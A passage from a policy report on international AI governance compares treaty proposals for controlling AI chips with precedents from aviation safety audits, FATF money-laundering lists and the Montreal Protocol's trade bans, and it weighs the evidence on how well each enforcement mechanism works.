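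The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council on which each has a veto. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own data centres. To address this, the draft would let each country check on the other with its own intelligence services. The draft would bring in Taiwan through a side arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the NPT.

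*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same rules on sales but spreads power more widely. Its council has fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states, and a simple majority can order an inspection. This removes the veto, but the United States and China would have to accept that other countries could outvote them on access to their most sensitive sites.

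Another proposal would control chips by buyer instead of by country. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an international council agree on lists of controlled chips and a system for classifying buyers. National export agencies would then approve each sale and set a quota for each buyer. States would also cap chip production, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets annual quotas for controlled medicines. A careful firm in a badly regulated country could still buy chips, and a trusted customer could not stockpile them without limit. But the agencies would have to judge far more buyers than there are countries, and a buyer could try to get round its quota by ordering through several companies.

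### Whether outsiders could get enough chips

All of this depends on non-members being unable to make leading chips or obtain them in large numbers.

Most countries cannot make AI chips themselves. According to Belfield, many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print their finest features, and two or three firms make most of the memory that AI chips need. A newcomer would have to reproduce all of these steps, as China is trying to do. Belfield wrote in 2024 that China was years if not decades away from self-sufficiency, and MIRI also describes its progress as slow.

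The number of chips an outsider would need depends on the limit members want to enforce. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 H100s would reach Belfield's 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about four months, and 100 would reach MIRI's 10<sup>24</sup> in the same time. At the 2025 price, the 10,000 chips would cost about $310 million and the 100 about $3 million. Smugglers could supply 100 chips much more easily than 10,000, so an export ban might keep non-members away from the frontier but could hardly hold them to MIRI's limit without help from inspectors or spies.

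Breaching that limit would not by itself produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous, to allow for improvements in algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a model that now takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, or two weeks on 1,000 H100s.

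For this reason the draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would not bind non-members, and MIRI accepts that their research could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips. But it thinks this would take a state with few chips many years, and it wants members to forbid their own researchers to help such states. This reply is reasonable, since the past rate of progress came from a worldwide industry with plenty of chips for experiments. It supports expecting a long delay, but doesn't show that the barrier would be permanent.

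Non-members could also use chips they already have, including some of the millions whose owners researchers have not traced. Belfield argues that stockpiles are of little use because each new generation of chips soon makes the last one uncompetitive. That argument holds under his plan, where chips keep improving, but MIRI's draft bans the design of better AI chips, so non-members' old chips would lose most of their value only as they wore out.

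Under MIRI's draft, non-members could still rent chips in member countries, because inspectors would be monitoring how those chips were used. Members could also forbid these rentals if they wanted to put more pressure on non-members. The scheme depends on knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that inspectors could establish this by counting chips in data centres. In future, signals sent by the chips could also show where they are.

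### If a chip-making state stays outside

Belfield thinks that an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He cites the rivalry between China and the United States, Chinese anger at American export controls, and fears of espionage. The agreement he proposes would then start without the country most likely to become an alternative supplier. This would matter little while Chinese factories could not meet domestic demand. If they produced a surplus, China could sell chips to every state that the agency had refused, and a refusal would be much less effective.

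Belfield answers that the agreement would treat China better than the controls in force when he wrote, which cut it off from advanced chips. China could regain access by accepting verification. But this offer becomes less attractive as China's own chips improve, so it would have to come early to have much effect.

MIRI's answer is to make China a founding member. It argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all belonged, any other country would find it virtually impossible to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That is probably right, but it doesn't cover what happens if China declines. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They also concede that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

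MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals cooperate when a threat is serious enough. China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan, and the United States and Iran fought on the same side in Iraq against Islamic State. In both cases, however, the enemy was already fighting. Governments would have to join MIRI's coalition because of a forecast, and give up the most profitable part of a growing industry before they knew whether the forecast was correct.

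If a state still refused to join, MIRI proposes banning imports of its AI services, so that firms in non-member countries could not undercut those that pay for safety and monitoring. The draft agreement mentions trade restrictions only in general terms, among the measures to try before force. An import ban would put little pressure on a chip-making state with a large home market. MIRI would add sanctions, visa bans, sabotage and limits on raw materials.

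Scher and colleagues give the examples of North Korea, which left the NPT and faced heavy sanctions, and Iran, whose nuclear programme other states have repeatedly sabotaged. They acknowledge that the sanctions were not enough to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Both countries are also far weaker than China, which has nuclear weapons and trades with almost every country. MIRI expects that some members might abandon the agreement and join the race if they doubted that they could stop an outsider.

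The NPT is a better precedent for Belfield's aim than for MIRI's. It has 191 members, and many people credit it with keeping the number of nuclear powers low, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining. A chip agreement with a similar record would still make most frontier AI safer. But Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a nuclear war, so their agreement would fail if even one state built a superintelligence without joining.

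They are also meant to stop a chip-making member from keeping its factories if it leaves. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A government determined to leave would probably refuse. The commentary suggests ways to make refusal less useful, such as switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working without regular approval from several countries.

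### States that never agreed to the rules

A state outside either agreement could object that the members are regulating it without its consent. Belfield expects a similar complaint, because critics of the NPT say it unfairly divides states into those that are allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. He says the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, both large buyers of chips, might resent losing access to them.

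Belfield replies that American export controls already affect buyers worldwide and will continue with or without an agreement. Under his plan, a refused state would at least know how to qualify. The division would also be less rigid than in the NPT, which recognises five nuclear-weapon states and gives no other country a way to become one. Any country could buy chips if it adopted the rules and passed inspection. Outsiders would still have no say in the rules, but those refused chips would remain free to make their own or find another seller.

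MIRI's draft goes further, because Article XII would let members attack a state that had never signed. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so states could act against it in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article covers self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The argument therefore holds only if one reads the Charter broadly and agrees with MIRI about the danger. Members would also promise not to treat a protective action as aggression, but a non-member that was attacked would have made no such promise and might well retaliate.

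Even members could be bound by rules they had not agreed to. Under MIRI's draft, an amendment takes effect once the Executive Council agrees, so the United States and China could together change every other member's obligations. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lets any member block an amendment. That protects smaller states but would make the treaty very hard to update as the technology changed.

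## Audits of states in civil aviation

Both treaty designs are modeled on nuclear arms control. The 2023 proposal for an IAIO borrows more from civil aviation. Governments have rated one another's aviation safety regulators for more than thirty years and restricted airlines from countries whose regulators fail.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, sets minimum standards in areas such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and accident investigation, and audits each state's ability to enforce them. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO, obliges members to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates and pilots' licences as long as the rules behind them meet the minimum. If a country falls below the minimum, other states may refuse its airlines, but they don't have to, and ICAO imposes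 no penalty. This resembles the basic form of the IAIO, in which each member decides for itself whether to restrict trade.

### How ICAO audits a government

ICAO began its audits in 1999, after fatal accidents had become more frequent in the late 1980s and 1990s. By the end of 2024 it had audited 187 states, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Auditors work through a standard list, which had 790 questions in the 2020 edition. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies them, so a country that passes 490 out of 700 scores 70 per cent. The questions cover eight things a state needs. Average scores for 159 states changed as follows:

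| What the state needs | 2014 (%) | 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Technical guidance and tools | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| A process for licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing surveillance of licence holders | 58.6 | 63.1 |
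| Action to resolve safety problems, including penalties | 55.1 | 57.1 |

The first five scores, which mostly measure what a government sets up, rose by 9.6 points on average, while the last three, which measure what its inspectors do, rose by 3.7. The IAIO would also have to judge whether regulators can enforce their laws, and the aviation scores suggest that this ability improves slowly.

Full audits are infrequent. The head of Thailand's aviation authority said that ICAO audits about 12 to 20 countries a year, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT* (2025). At that rate, an average country would wait between ten and sixteen years. ICAO visits riskier countries sooner and checks some corrections between full audits, but ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports that the official who runs the audit programme sees a need to explore time limits on old results. Frontier AI changes much faster than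 aviation, so an AI auditor would have to return far more often.

ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" for the worst failings and puts a red flag beside the country's name on its website. According to ICAO, quoted in JURIST's *Thailand aviation safety measures fall below UN agency standard* (2015), the label means that the state is not supervising airlines and aircraft well enough, not necessarily that any of them is unsafe. Publication lets other governments act on the finding. States had to agree to publication first, and FlightGlobal credits ICAO's president at the time, Assad Kotaite, with persuading many developing countries to accept it.

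### American and European ratings

The United States and the European Union also make their own assessments. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or share flight codes with American airlines. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes this as a judgement of the country's oversight, not of individual airlines. The FAA uses ICAO's standards, not its own regulations. Countries that meet ICAO's standards are in Category 1, and those that do not are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing American routes but cannot add new ones, and American airlines can no longer sell seats on their flights under an American flight code.

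Rating countries can penalise a careful airline for its government's failings. The FAA downgraded Malaysia in 2019 because of its regulator, although Malaysia Airlines had met the requirements of the airline industry's safety audit (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021, *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*). The ratings also brought early accusations of protectionism. FlightGlobal reported that 25 of the 34 countries with low ratings at the time were in Latin America and the Caribbean. American airlines could keep flying to those countries without restriction, so a downgrade gave them an advantage over local competitors.

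The EU created its own list of banned airlines after crashes by several foreign airlines killed European citizens in the early 2000s. Investigators found that inadequate oversight was a common factor, according to Pierobon (2016). The European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a country certifies. The Commission uses ICAO's audits among other sources, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. In June 2026 the list contained 154 banned airlines, 126 of them banned because of inadequate oversight in the 16 countries that had certified them. These figures come from a Commission press release reproduced in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026).

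A banned airline may also lose customers on routes outside Europe. The European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports a survey in which only 8 per cent of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline. But bans don't always bring quick reform. All Kyrgyz airlines were on the list from 2006 until June 2026. To get the ban lifted, Kyrgyzstan's regulator suspended the operating certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, according to ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026).

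In shipping, the ratings come from inspections of vessels. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement among European and Canadian maritime authorities, members pool their results and rank flag states (the countries where ships are registered) by how often inspectors detain their ships, so a government cannot improve its ranking with good paperwork alone. Ships from poorly ranked states face more inspections, and a ship detained repeatedly can lose access to the region's ports. But a shipowner can register a ship under another flag, and an AI firm might move its headquarters to a certified country. A certificate would therefore have to depend on where the firm trains and runs its models.

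### Thailand's downgrade and recovery

ICAO audited Thailand in January 2015 and found 33 significant safety concerns, mainly about how the government certified airlines. The country's overall score was 33.53 per cent. ICAO told other governments in March, before it made the finding public. Japan blocked new flights from Thailand, and Thai AirAsia X, NokScoot and Asia Atlantic Airlines were among the airlines that had to cancel flights, according to The Jakarta Post's *Thai airlines face scrutiny over safety bans new flights* (2015). Existing flights continued. Thailand did not correct the problems within 90 days, and ICAO posted the red flag on 18 June.

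The FAA did its own assessment of Thailand in July and downgraded it to Category 2 in December. The downgrade had little immediate effect because Thai Airways had dropped its last American route in October (ch-aviation, *US FAA downgrades Thailand to Category 2*, 2015). Japan's restrictions had already disrupted airlines' plans.

Thai officials acknowledged that the industry had outgrown its regulators, according to Wings Magazine's *Thailand’s aviation sector gets downgrade from FAA* (2015). The new Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT) took over from the old aviation department. It sought help from British, French, Japanese and EU experts and made airlines requalify for their operating certificates. Twelve airlines could not fly internationally until they requalified, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins.

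ICAO's auditors returned in September 2017, and ICAO removed the flag on 6 October. By then eleven airlines had new certificates, according to CAAT (2017). Thailand's overall audit score had reached only 41.11 per cent, but the country only had to resolve the 33 most serious concerns to lose the flag.

The FAA left Thailand in Category 2 for another seven and a half years. It began a reassessment in November 2024, identified 36 problems and restored Category 1 on 22 April 2025, according to CAAT's *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025). A country could therefore have no ICAO red flag and still fail the American assessment, even though the FAA also used ICAO's standards. One likely reason for the delay is that little trade was at stake. No airline was flying between Thailand and the United States when the rating was restored, according to ch-aviation's *US FAA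 reinstates Thailand's IASA Category 1* (2025).

Mexico regained its rating much faster. The FAA downgraded it in May 2021 and restored its rating in September 2023, after sending experts several times to help, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023). Mexican airlines depend heavily on flights to the United States, so their government had more reason to act quickly. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the expectation that conditional market access works best on countries with sales to lose.

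Thailand scored 88.03 per cent in its 2025 audit, up from 61.60. CAAT's *Thailand's Experience in Preparing for and Undergoing the ICAO USOAP CMA Audit* (2026) describes how staff rehearsed interviews, assembled a folder of evidence for each question and ran a command centre to handle the auditors' requests. CAAT also updated its regulations and inspection records, so some of the gain probably reflects better oversight, but some may reflect skill at passing audits. The score can also change without any change in the country, as in January 2022, when it fell from 66.08 to 61.60 per cent because ICAO had revised its questions.

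### Whether downgrades make flying safer

A downgrade puts pressure on a government only if it harms the country, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Sarmidi and colleagues compared annual passenger numbers from 1994 to 2018 in six countries that the FAA had downgraded and twelve comparison countries. They estimated that a downgrade reduced passenger numbers by 22.7 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, running from a fall of about 42 per cent to a rise of about 3 per cent. Their published equation also has no term for each country's usual level of traffic, so the estimate may reflect the downgraded countries having had fewer passengers to begin with. They also cite a 2015 study of the Philippines by Manuela and Vera, which found that the American downgrade had a minimal effect on aviation there, while the EU ban that followed significantly reduced tourism.

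*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) used a statistical model to compare countries' compliance with ICAO's standards with their fatality rates. It found that fatality rates were associated with compliance, GDP and population. An earlier thesis (Spence, 2013) found that countries with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, whatever their wealth or the size of their aviation industry. That makes it less likely that wealth alone explains the relationship. But a competent government may both satisfy auditors and keep aircraft safe in other ways, such as by providing better airports. Neither study tested what happens after a country is downgraded.

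Scores rose by 4.94 points on average in ICAO's repeat audits, and ICAO sees this as a sign that its audits improve oversight. But the score fell in 39 cases (about 44 per cent), by an average of 15.34 points, and rose in 50, by an average of 20.76. Without a comparison group, it is also hard to know how much of the improvement in those 50 cases would have happened anyway.

Falling accident totals are even weaker evidence that audits improve safety. ICAO compares the actual number of fatal accidents with a projection that applies the lowest accident rate from 1975 to 1999 to later traffic. This assumes that the rate would never have fallen below that level without the audits. If better aircraft alone had reduced the rate by 3 per cent a year, it would have fallen by more than half after 25 years, and the gap between the projected and actual totals would include that improvement along with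 any effect of the audits. ICAO itself says that technology and other safety measures contributed. Researchers also cannot easily compare audited countries with others, because ICAO has audited nearly every state. A better test would compare crash rates over time in downgraded countries and in similar countries that kept their rating, but it would need many downgrades because fatal crashes are rare.

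### How far AI resembles aviation

ICAO's method of auditing governments with a standard list of questions could be used for AI, but the penalty would be harder to copy. Airliners are few compared with copies of software, and each is registered in one country and must land where officials can inspect it. A firm in one country may train an AI model that a firm in a second country adapts and a firm in a third runs, so no single government is responsible for the model and there is no point of entry at which to inspect it.

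Aviation also largely avoids the free-rider problem. When the United States or the EU restricts an unsafe airline, much of the benefit goes to that government's own travelers, so it has reason to act even if no one else does. A ban on an unsafe chatbot could work the same way if the main danger were to the chatbot's users. But a ban would give a country little protection from a model that helps someone abroad make a biological weapon, so the free-rider problem would return for such dangers.

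States also agree on what a plane crash is, so they can count crashes, investigate the causes and revise the rules. AI incidents are harder to define and trace. Investigators may never learn that a model helped to plan a cyberattack, and governments may disagree about whether a biased or manipulative answer is a safety failure. To prevent the catastrophes that most concern supporters of an IAIO, regulators would need good rules before the first accident.

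The large powers still share an interest in safe flights despite their rivalry elsewhere. In April 2025 the United States was restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China, yet the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025) still listed China in Category 1. An AI certificate would be harder to keep separate from that rivalry, because it could determine access to those chips. The aviation penalties described here also fell on countries with much smaller economies than the United States or the EU, whereas an AI scheme would have to work on the United States and China.

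Even in aviation, where countries' interests are closer than in AI, the United States and the EU have kept their own ratings alongside ICAO's audits. They would probably want to do the same with AI. Under the IAIO proposal, however, national trade laws would refer to one organisation's decisions. Separate ratings would let a country or bloc with a large market act when the international auditor was too lenient. They would also let it keep a country's products out after the auditor had cleared that country, as the FAA did with Thailand's new routes.

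## The money-laundering lists of the Financial Action Task Force

Under the international rules against money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime as legal income), the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Private banks then penalize those countries by making it more expensive to do business there, whereas in aviation a government has to decide to restrict another country's airlines. Trager and colleagues name FATF as one of their three models for an IAIO, alongside the aviation and shipping agencies.

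### How a club's rules reached nearly every country

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries founded FATF in 1989 to deal with the profits of the drug trade. It later took on terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. No treaty gives it powers. Its standard consists of 40 recommendations to governments. Among other things, a government should make banks check who their customers are, keep records and report suspicious payments. It should also be able to find out who really owns a company and to confiscate criminal assets.

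In 2022 FATF had only 39 members, two of them regional organisations, but they accounted for about 85 per cent of world GDP, according to FATF (2022). Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies that apply the same standard, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to it. Staying out would not protect a government, because FATF can list any country, and the members are home to most of the banks an outsider needs for foreign payments.

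*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes how countries evaluate one another. About five experts, including a lawyer, a financial specialist and someone from law enforcement, spend around ten working days in the country under evaluation. At least 27 weeks later, the plenary, FATF's full meeting, discusses their report and decides its final wording.

### Laws on the books and results

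The evaluators rate each country on technical compliance and effectiveness. The technical compliance ratings measure the country's laws and institutions against the 40 recommendations, and the effectiveness ratings cover 11 outcomes that the laws should produce. A country that makes banks report suspicious payments could do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness if nobody investigates the reports. FATF began using the effectiveness ratings in 2013, and its president wrote in the 2012–13 annual report that no other standard-setting body had yet taken this step.

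Countries have scored much better on technical compliance than on effectiveness. The share with satisfactory technical compliance rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But 97 per cent of the 120 countries evaluated had only low or moderate effectiveness at preventing laundering through banks and other private firms, and 10 per cent supervised those firms effectively. While 52 per cent had adequate laws on revealing the real owners of companies, only 9 per cent were substantially effective at it.

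Part of the gap comes from the way FATF compiled the figures. It updated the technical ratings when countries changed their laws after an evaluation, but it took the effectiveness ratings from the original reports. Some countries may have improved since then without a change in their effectiveness ratings. That seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 52 and 9 per cent, though, and FATF itself says that many countries take a "tick box" approach to adopting laws. ICAO's audits similarly show larger gains in what governments set up than in what their inspectors do.

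FATF responded by redesigning the evaluations. In the new round, countries face evaluation more often, evaluators give more weight to results, and the follow-up concentrates on specific actions. FATF adopted the first two reports, on Belgium and Malaysia, in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). The round will take nearly six years, so it is too early to know whether it will improve enforcement or only make governments better at preparing for evaluations.

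### The lists in 2026

FATF updates its lists three times a year. Countries on the grey list have serious weaknesses but have agreed to fix them by set deadlines. The black list is for countries that have made too little progress or won't cooperate. FATF asks all governments to require extra checks on dealings with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to impose countermeasures such as restrictions on financial transactions. It doesn't ask for these measures against grey-listed countries. Monaco Life's *FATF recognises Monaco's progress on anti-money laundering reforms but work remains* explains that grey-listing brings no automatic sanctions and that governments need only take the risk into account.

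The grey list changed at all three meetings in 2026:

| Meeting | Added | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| February | Kuwait, Papua New Guinea | None |
| June | Bosnia and Herzegovina, Iraq | Algeria, Namibia |
| October | None | Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Monaco |

FATF (2026) announced the February additions, and U.S. Treasury (2026) summarised the June changes. The October removals left 18 countries and territories on the grey list. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that the black list still included Iran and North Korea, which face countermeasures, and Myanmar, which faces extra checks. Vietnam remained on the grey list with a warning. *International cooperation*, a summary by the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA, says FATF will consider next steps if Vietnam has not made tangible improvements by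 the next plenary.

### How banks turn a listing into a penalty

After each update, national regulators notify financial firms. In October 2026 the US Treasury's financial-crime office told American financial institutions to consider FATF's position on the listed countries when reviewing their policies. In *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs likewise tells firms to keep up to date with the grey list. Neither notice forbids payments to grey-listed countries.

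Many banks sort countries into risk categories in automated compliance systems, and according to Lagarda and Verastegui they typically change a country's category only when FATF publishes its decision. After the change, a bank can ask more questions about each customer, monitor payments more closely and lower its lending limits. It may also close the accounts it holds for banks in the listed country. A small country's banks use these correspondent accounts to make and receive payments in dollars or euros.

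Suppose a New York bank earns $200,000 a year from the accounts of banks in a small country and spends $120,000 a year checking their payments. If grey-listing doubles the cost of the checks, the bank loses $40,000 a year and has good reason to close the accounts. If it earned $5 million a year from a larger country, it could pay for much more checking and keep the accounts open. The small country may therefore lose its access to dollars even though the bank has found no crime.

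This arrangement largely avoids the free-rider problem. In the earlier example of ten states, each state lost money by imposing a ban and hoped that others would do it. A bank benefits from dropping a risky customer because it saves on compliance and lowers its risk of a fine. Governments still have to supervise the banks, but they don't need to agree on a new penalty for each offender. In a book that Lawfare reviewed, the political scientist Julia Morse argues that FATF came to rely on banks because it cannot regulate commercial finance itself. The lists also reduce the political damage the United States would face if it named or sanctioned countries alone.

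### What a listing costs

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021). It used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 81 mostly emerging and developing countries, 28 of which had been grey-listed. Because many other things affect foreign investment, such as American interest rates and a country's credit rating, the paper used an algorithm to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates, keeping those that best predicted either capital flows or grey-listing. It found that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6 per cent of GDP (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 10.5). Direct investment, portfolio investment and other inflows such as bank loans all fell.

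That is a very large effect, since only a quarter of the emerging and developing countries in Kida and Paetzold's data had a bigger quarterly drop during the global financial crisis. The estimate is an average over the seven quarters centred on the announcement, and it falls to 4.8 per cent if the window includes only one quarter on either side. Grey-listing observations made up only 0.7 per cent of the data. Kida and Paetzold got similar results when they rebalanced the sample, but rebalancing cannot add cases of grey-listing.

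Lagarda and Verastegui of the Inter-American Development Bank used similar methods on 86 countries, 45 of them grey-listed, and found a much smaller effect. Banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, or $10 billion a quarter, the IMF estimate implies a loss of $760 million in foreign capital each quarter. The newer study's central estimate for capital inflows, 2.3 per cent, implies a loss of $230 million.

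They also looked for a sudden change on the publication date and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is useful evidence because a slow economic decline could explain low inflows around the time of a listing but would not normally cause a sudden drop on that date. Kida and Paetzold found that outflows fell when a country was listed, which offset part of the lost inflows, whereas Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital outflows rose.

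The earlier studies that Kida and Paetzold review had more mixed results. Kudrle (2009) found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens, and Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2016) found no consistent effect on total bank flows across 126 countries. Collin, Cook and Soramaki (2016) counted international payments and found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer, but found no consistent change in the number they sent. Morse (2019) estimated that bank inflows fell by 15 to 16 per cent, but her sample included only ten grey-listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui cite later research showing that these results depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing.

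The average effect of a listing is probably modest. Banks have many other sources of information, including sanctions lists and commercial databases on individual customers, so they often learn little from a FATF listing. But a government cannot know in advance how a listing would affect its own banks, and fear of being listed may be enough to make it change its laws.

### Less laundering, or better paperwork

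None of these studies measures crime. Lagarda and Verastegui say that their results concern pressure on formal finance, not reductions in money laundering. Their data leave out informal transfer systems and stablecoins (digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar). Some of the missing money may have moved to these channels, where it is harder to trace.

It is uncertain whether the rules reduce laundering at all. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) note a lack of evidence on this and cite estimates that authorities intercept between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent of illicit funds. The rules may still deter some criminals and raise costs for others, so the low figure does not prove that they fail. Because nobody can directly count prevented crimes or undetected laundering, FATF's evaluators have to judge effectiveness from things like supervision and prosecutions.

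Governments may also have more to fear from being blacklisted than from money laundering itself. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared each blacklisted country with a weighted average of similar countries. Listing lowered GDP per person in a third of the sample, while news of a major laundering case did no measurable harm to a country's economy. If that is right, a finance minister who cares only about growth has reason to do what gets the country off the list, but little reason to do more.

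FATF grey-listed Turkey in 2021 and removed it from the list in June 2024. Washington Examiner's *Turkey delisting exposes financial watchdog's blind spot* (2024), an opinion article republished by an advocacy think tank, argued that Turkey had met the technical requirements while still supporting Hamas. FATF (2026) adopted a new evaluation of Turkey two years after the removal, which gave the evaluators another chance to examine results.

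### Complaints about fairness

A small group of mostly rich countries wrote rules that now apply to nearly every country. FATF has begun to invite non-member countries to its meetings as guests. Nigeria and Jamaica took part for the first time in October 2025, alongside Kenya (FATF, 2025). At the same meeting, FATF removed Nigeria from the grey list. Guests can give their views, but their seats are temporary and do not make them members.

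Critics also say the lists leave out powerful countries. Afronomicslaw (2024), a site on international economic law and Africa, points out that FATF had never listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, which it counts among the leading suppliers of financial secrecy. It makes a similar complaint about Canada, where studies between 2017 and 2022 revealed widespread laundering in British Columbia. *Do Things Fall Apart?* (2024) argues that the lists fall disproportionately on developing countries because of implicit biases.

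Weaker regulators could explain some of this imbalance. In FATF's own review, more than 80 per cent of its members understood and responded to their risks well, compared with 19 per cent of countries that belonged only to regional bodies. FATF has also listed some of its members, including Turkey and South Africa. But a country can have competent regulators and still handle large amounts of dirty money because its financial sector is big. A rating based mainly on the quality of controls can miss this.

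Poorer countries also suffer more once FATF lists them. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital inflows fell by 2.5 per cent of quarterly GDP in emerging and developing economies and by 1.2 per cent in advanced ones. Only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss came back after removal from the list, probably because banks must pay to reopen the correspondent accounts they closed. A country that completes every reform can therefore still receive less capital than it did before it was listed.

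A charity that sends small sums to a conflict zone also brings a bank little profit and requires a lot of checking. In June 2026 FATF changed its recommendation on terrorist sanctions so that the sanctions would not block humanitarian aid, according to *Підсумки Пленарного засідання FATF, 17-19 червня 2026 року* (2026) from Ukraine's Ministry of Finance. The change removes a legal obstacle, but a bank may still close the charity's account because it costs too much to keep.

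### What an AI certifier could copy

An AI certifier could adopt much of FATF's procedure without a treaty. It could rate laws and results separately, use experts from other countries as evaluators, and work through regional bodies. The IAIO's proposed outcome tests already follow this model. A grey list would also be useful. Auditors might hesitate to withdraw a certificate, since members would then have to cut off trade. They could more easily put a country on a public list with a deadline, and its customers and investors could start preparing for a withdrawal.

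The penalty is harder to copy because it relies on banks as intermediaries. Most large international payments pass through banks, which keep records of their customers and which regulators can fine. AI has no equivalent intermediary that covers the whole trade. Someone can download an open-weight model without one, and a company that uses a foreign chatbot has no general duty to ask how well the developer's government regulates AI.

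Cloud companies and data-centre operators are the closest equivalent to banks, since they know who rents their chips. If regulators made them liable for serving developers from uncertified countries, they might charge those developers more or turn them away, much as banks do with customers from listed countries. Governments would have to create that liability first. Some of these companies also build frontier models themselves, so they could use a country's listing as an excuse to refuse service to a competitor based there.

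Cloud companies would also find it much easier to stop serving a small country than a leading AI power. The three largest are American, and if the certifier listed the United States, they would have to treat their home market as risky.

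## The ozone treaty's ban on trade with non-members

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, requires every member to stop trading in those chemicals with states outside the treaty. Members don't have to wait for an auditor's verdict, as they do in aviation, or for banks to react, as they do with FATF's lists.

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and electronics factories, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. A tonne of CFCs does the same harm wherever it escapes, which creates a free-rider problem. The original treaty required members to halve their production and consumption of five CFCs by 1998 and to freeze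 production and consumption of three halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Members later agreed to earlier deadlines, so rich members gave up nearly all CFCs by the end of 1995, while developing countries had until 2010.

### Chemicals and the goods that contain them

Article 4 first restricted trade in the chemicals themselves. From January 1990, a year after the treaty took effect, members could not import CFCs or halons from non-members. The export rule was looser at first. The 1987 text, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 4*, required only developing-country members to stop exporting the chemicals to non-members, starting in 1993.

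The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that rich members faced an accounting rule instead. The treaty defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 these members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to a non-member had to report consumption of 100 tonnes rather than 80, so the sale used up part of its own allowance. This gave exporters a reason to press their customers' governments to join. Amendments soon replaced the rule by banning all members from exporting to non-members.

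The next target was goods containing the chemicals. Members agreed on a list of six kinds:

- vehicle air conditioners
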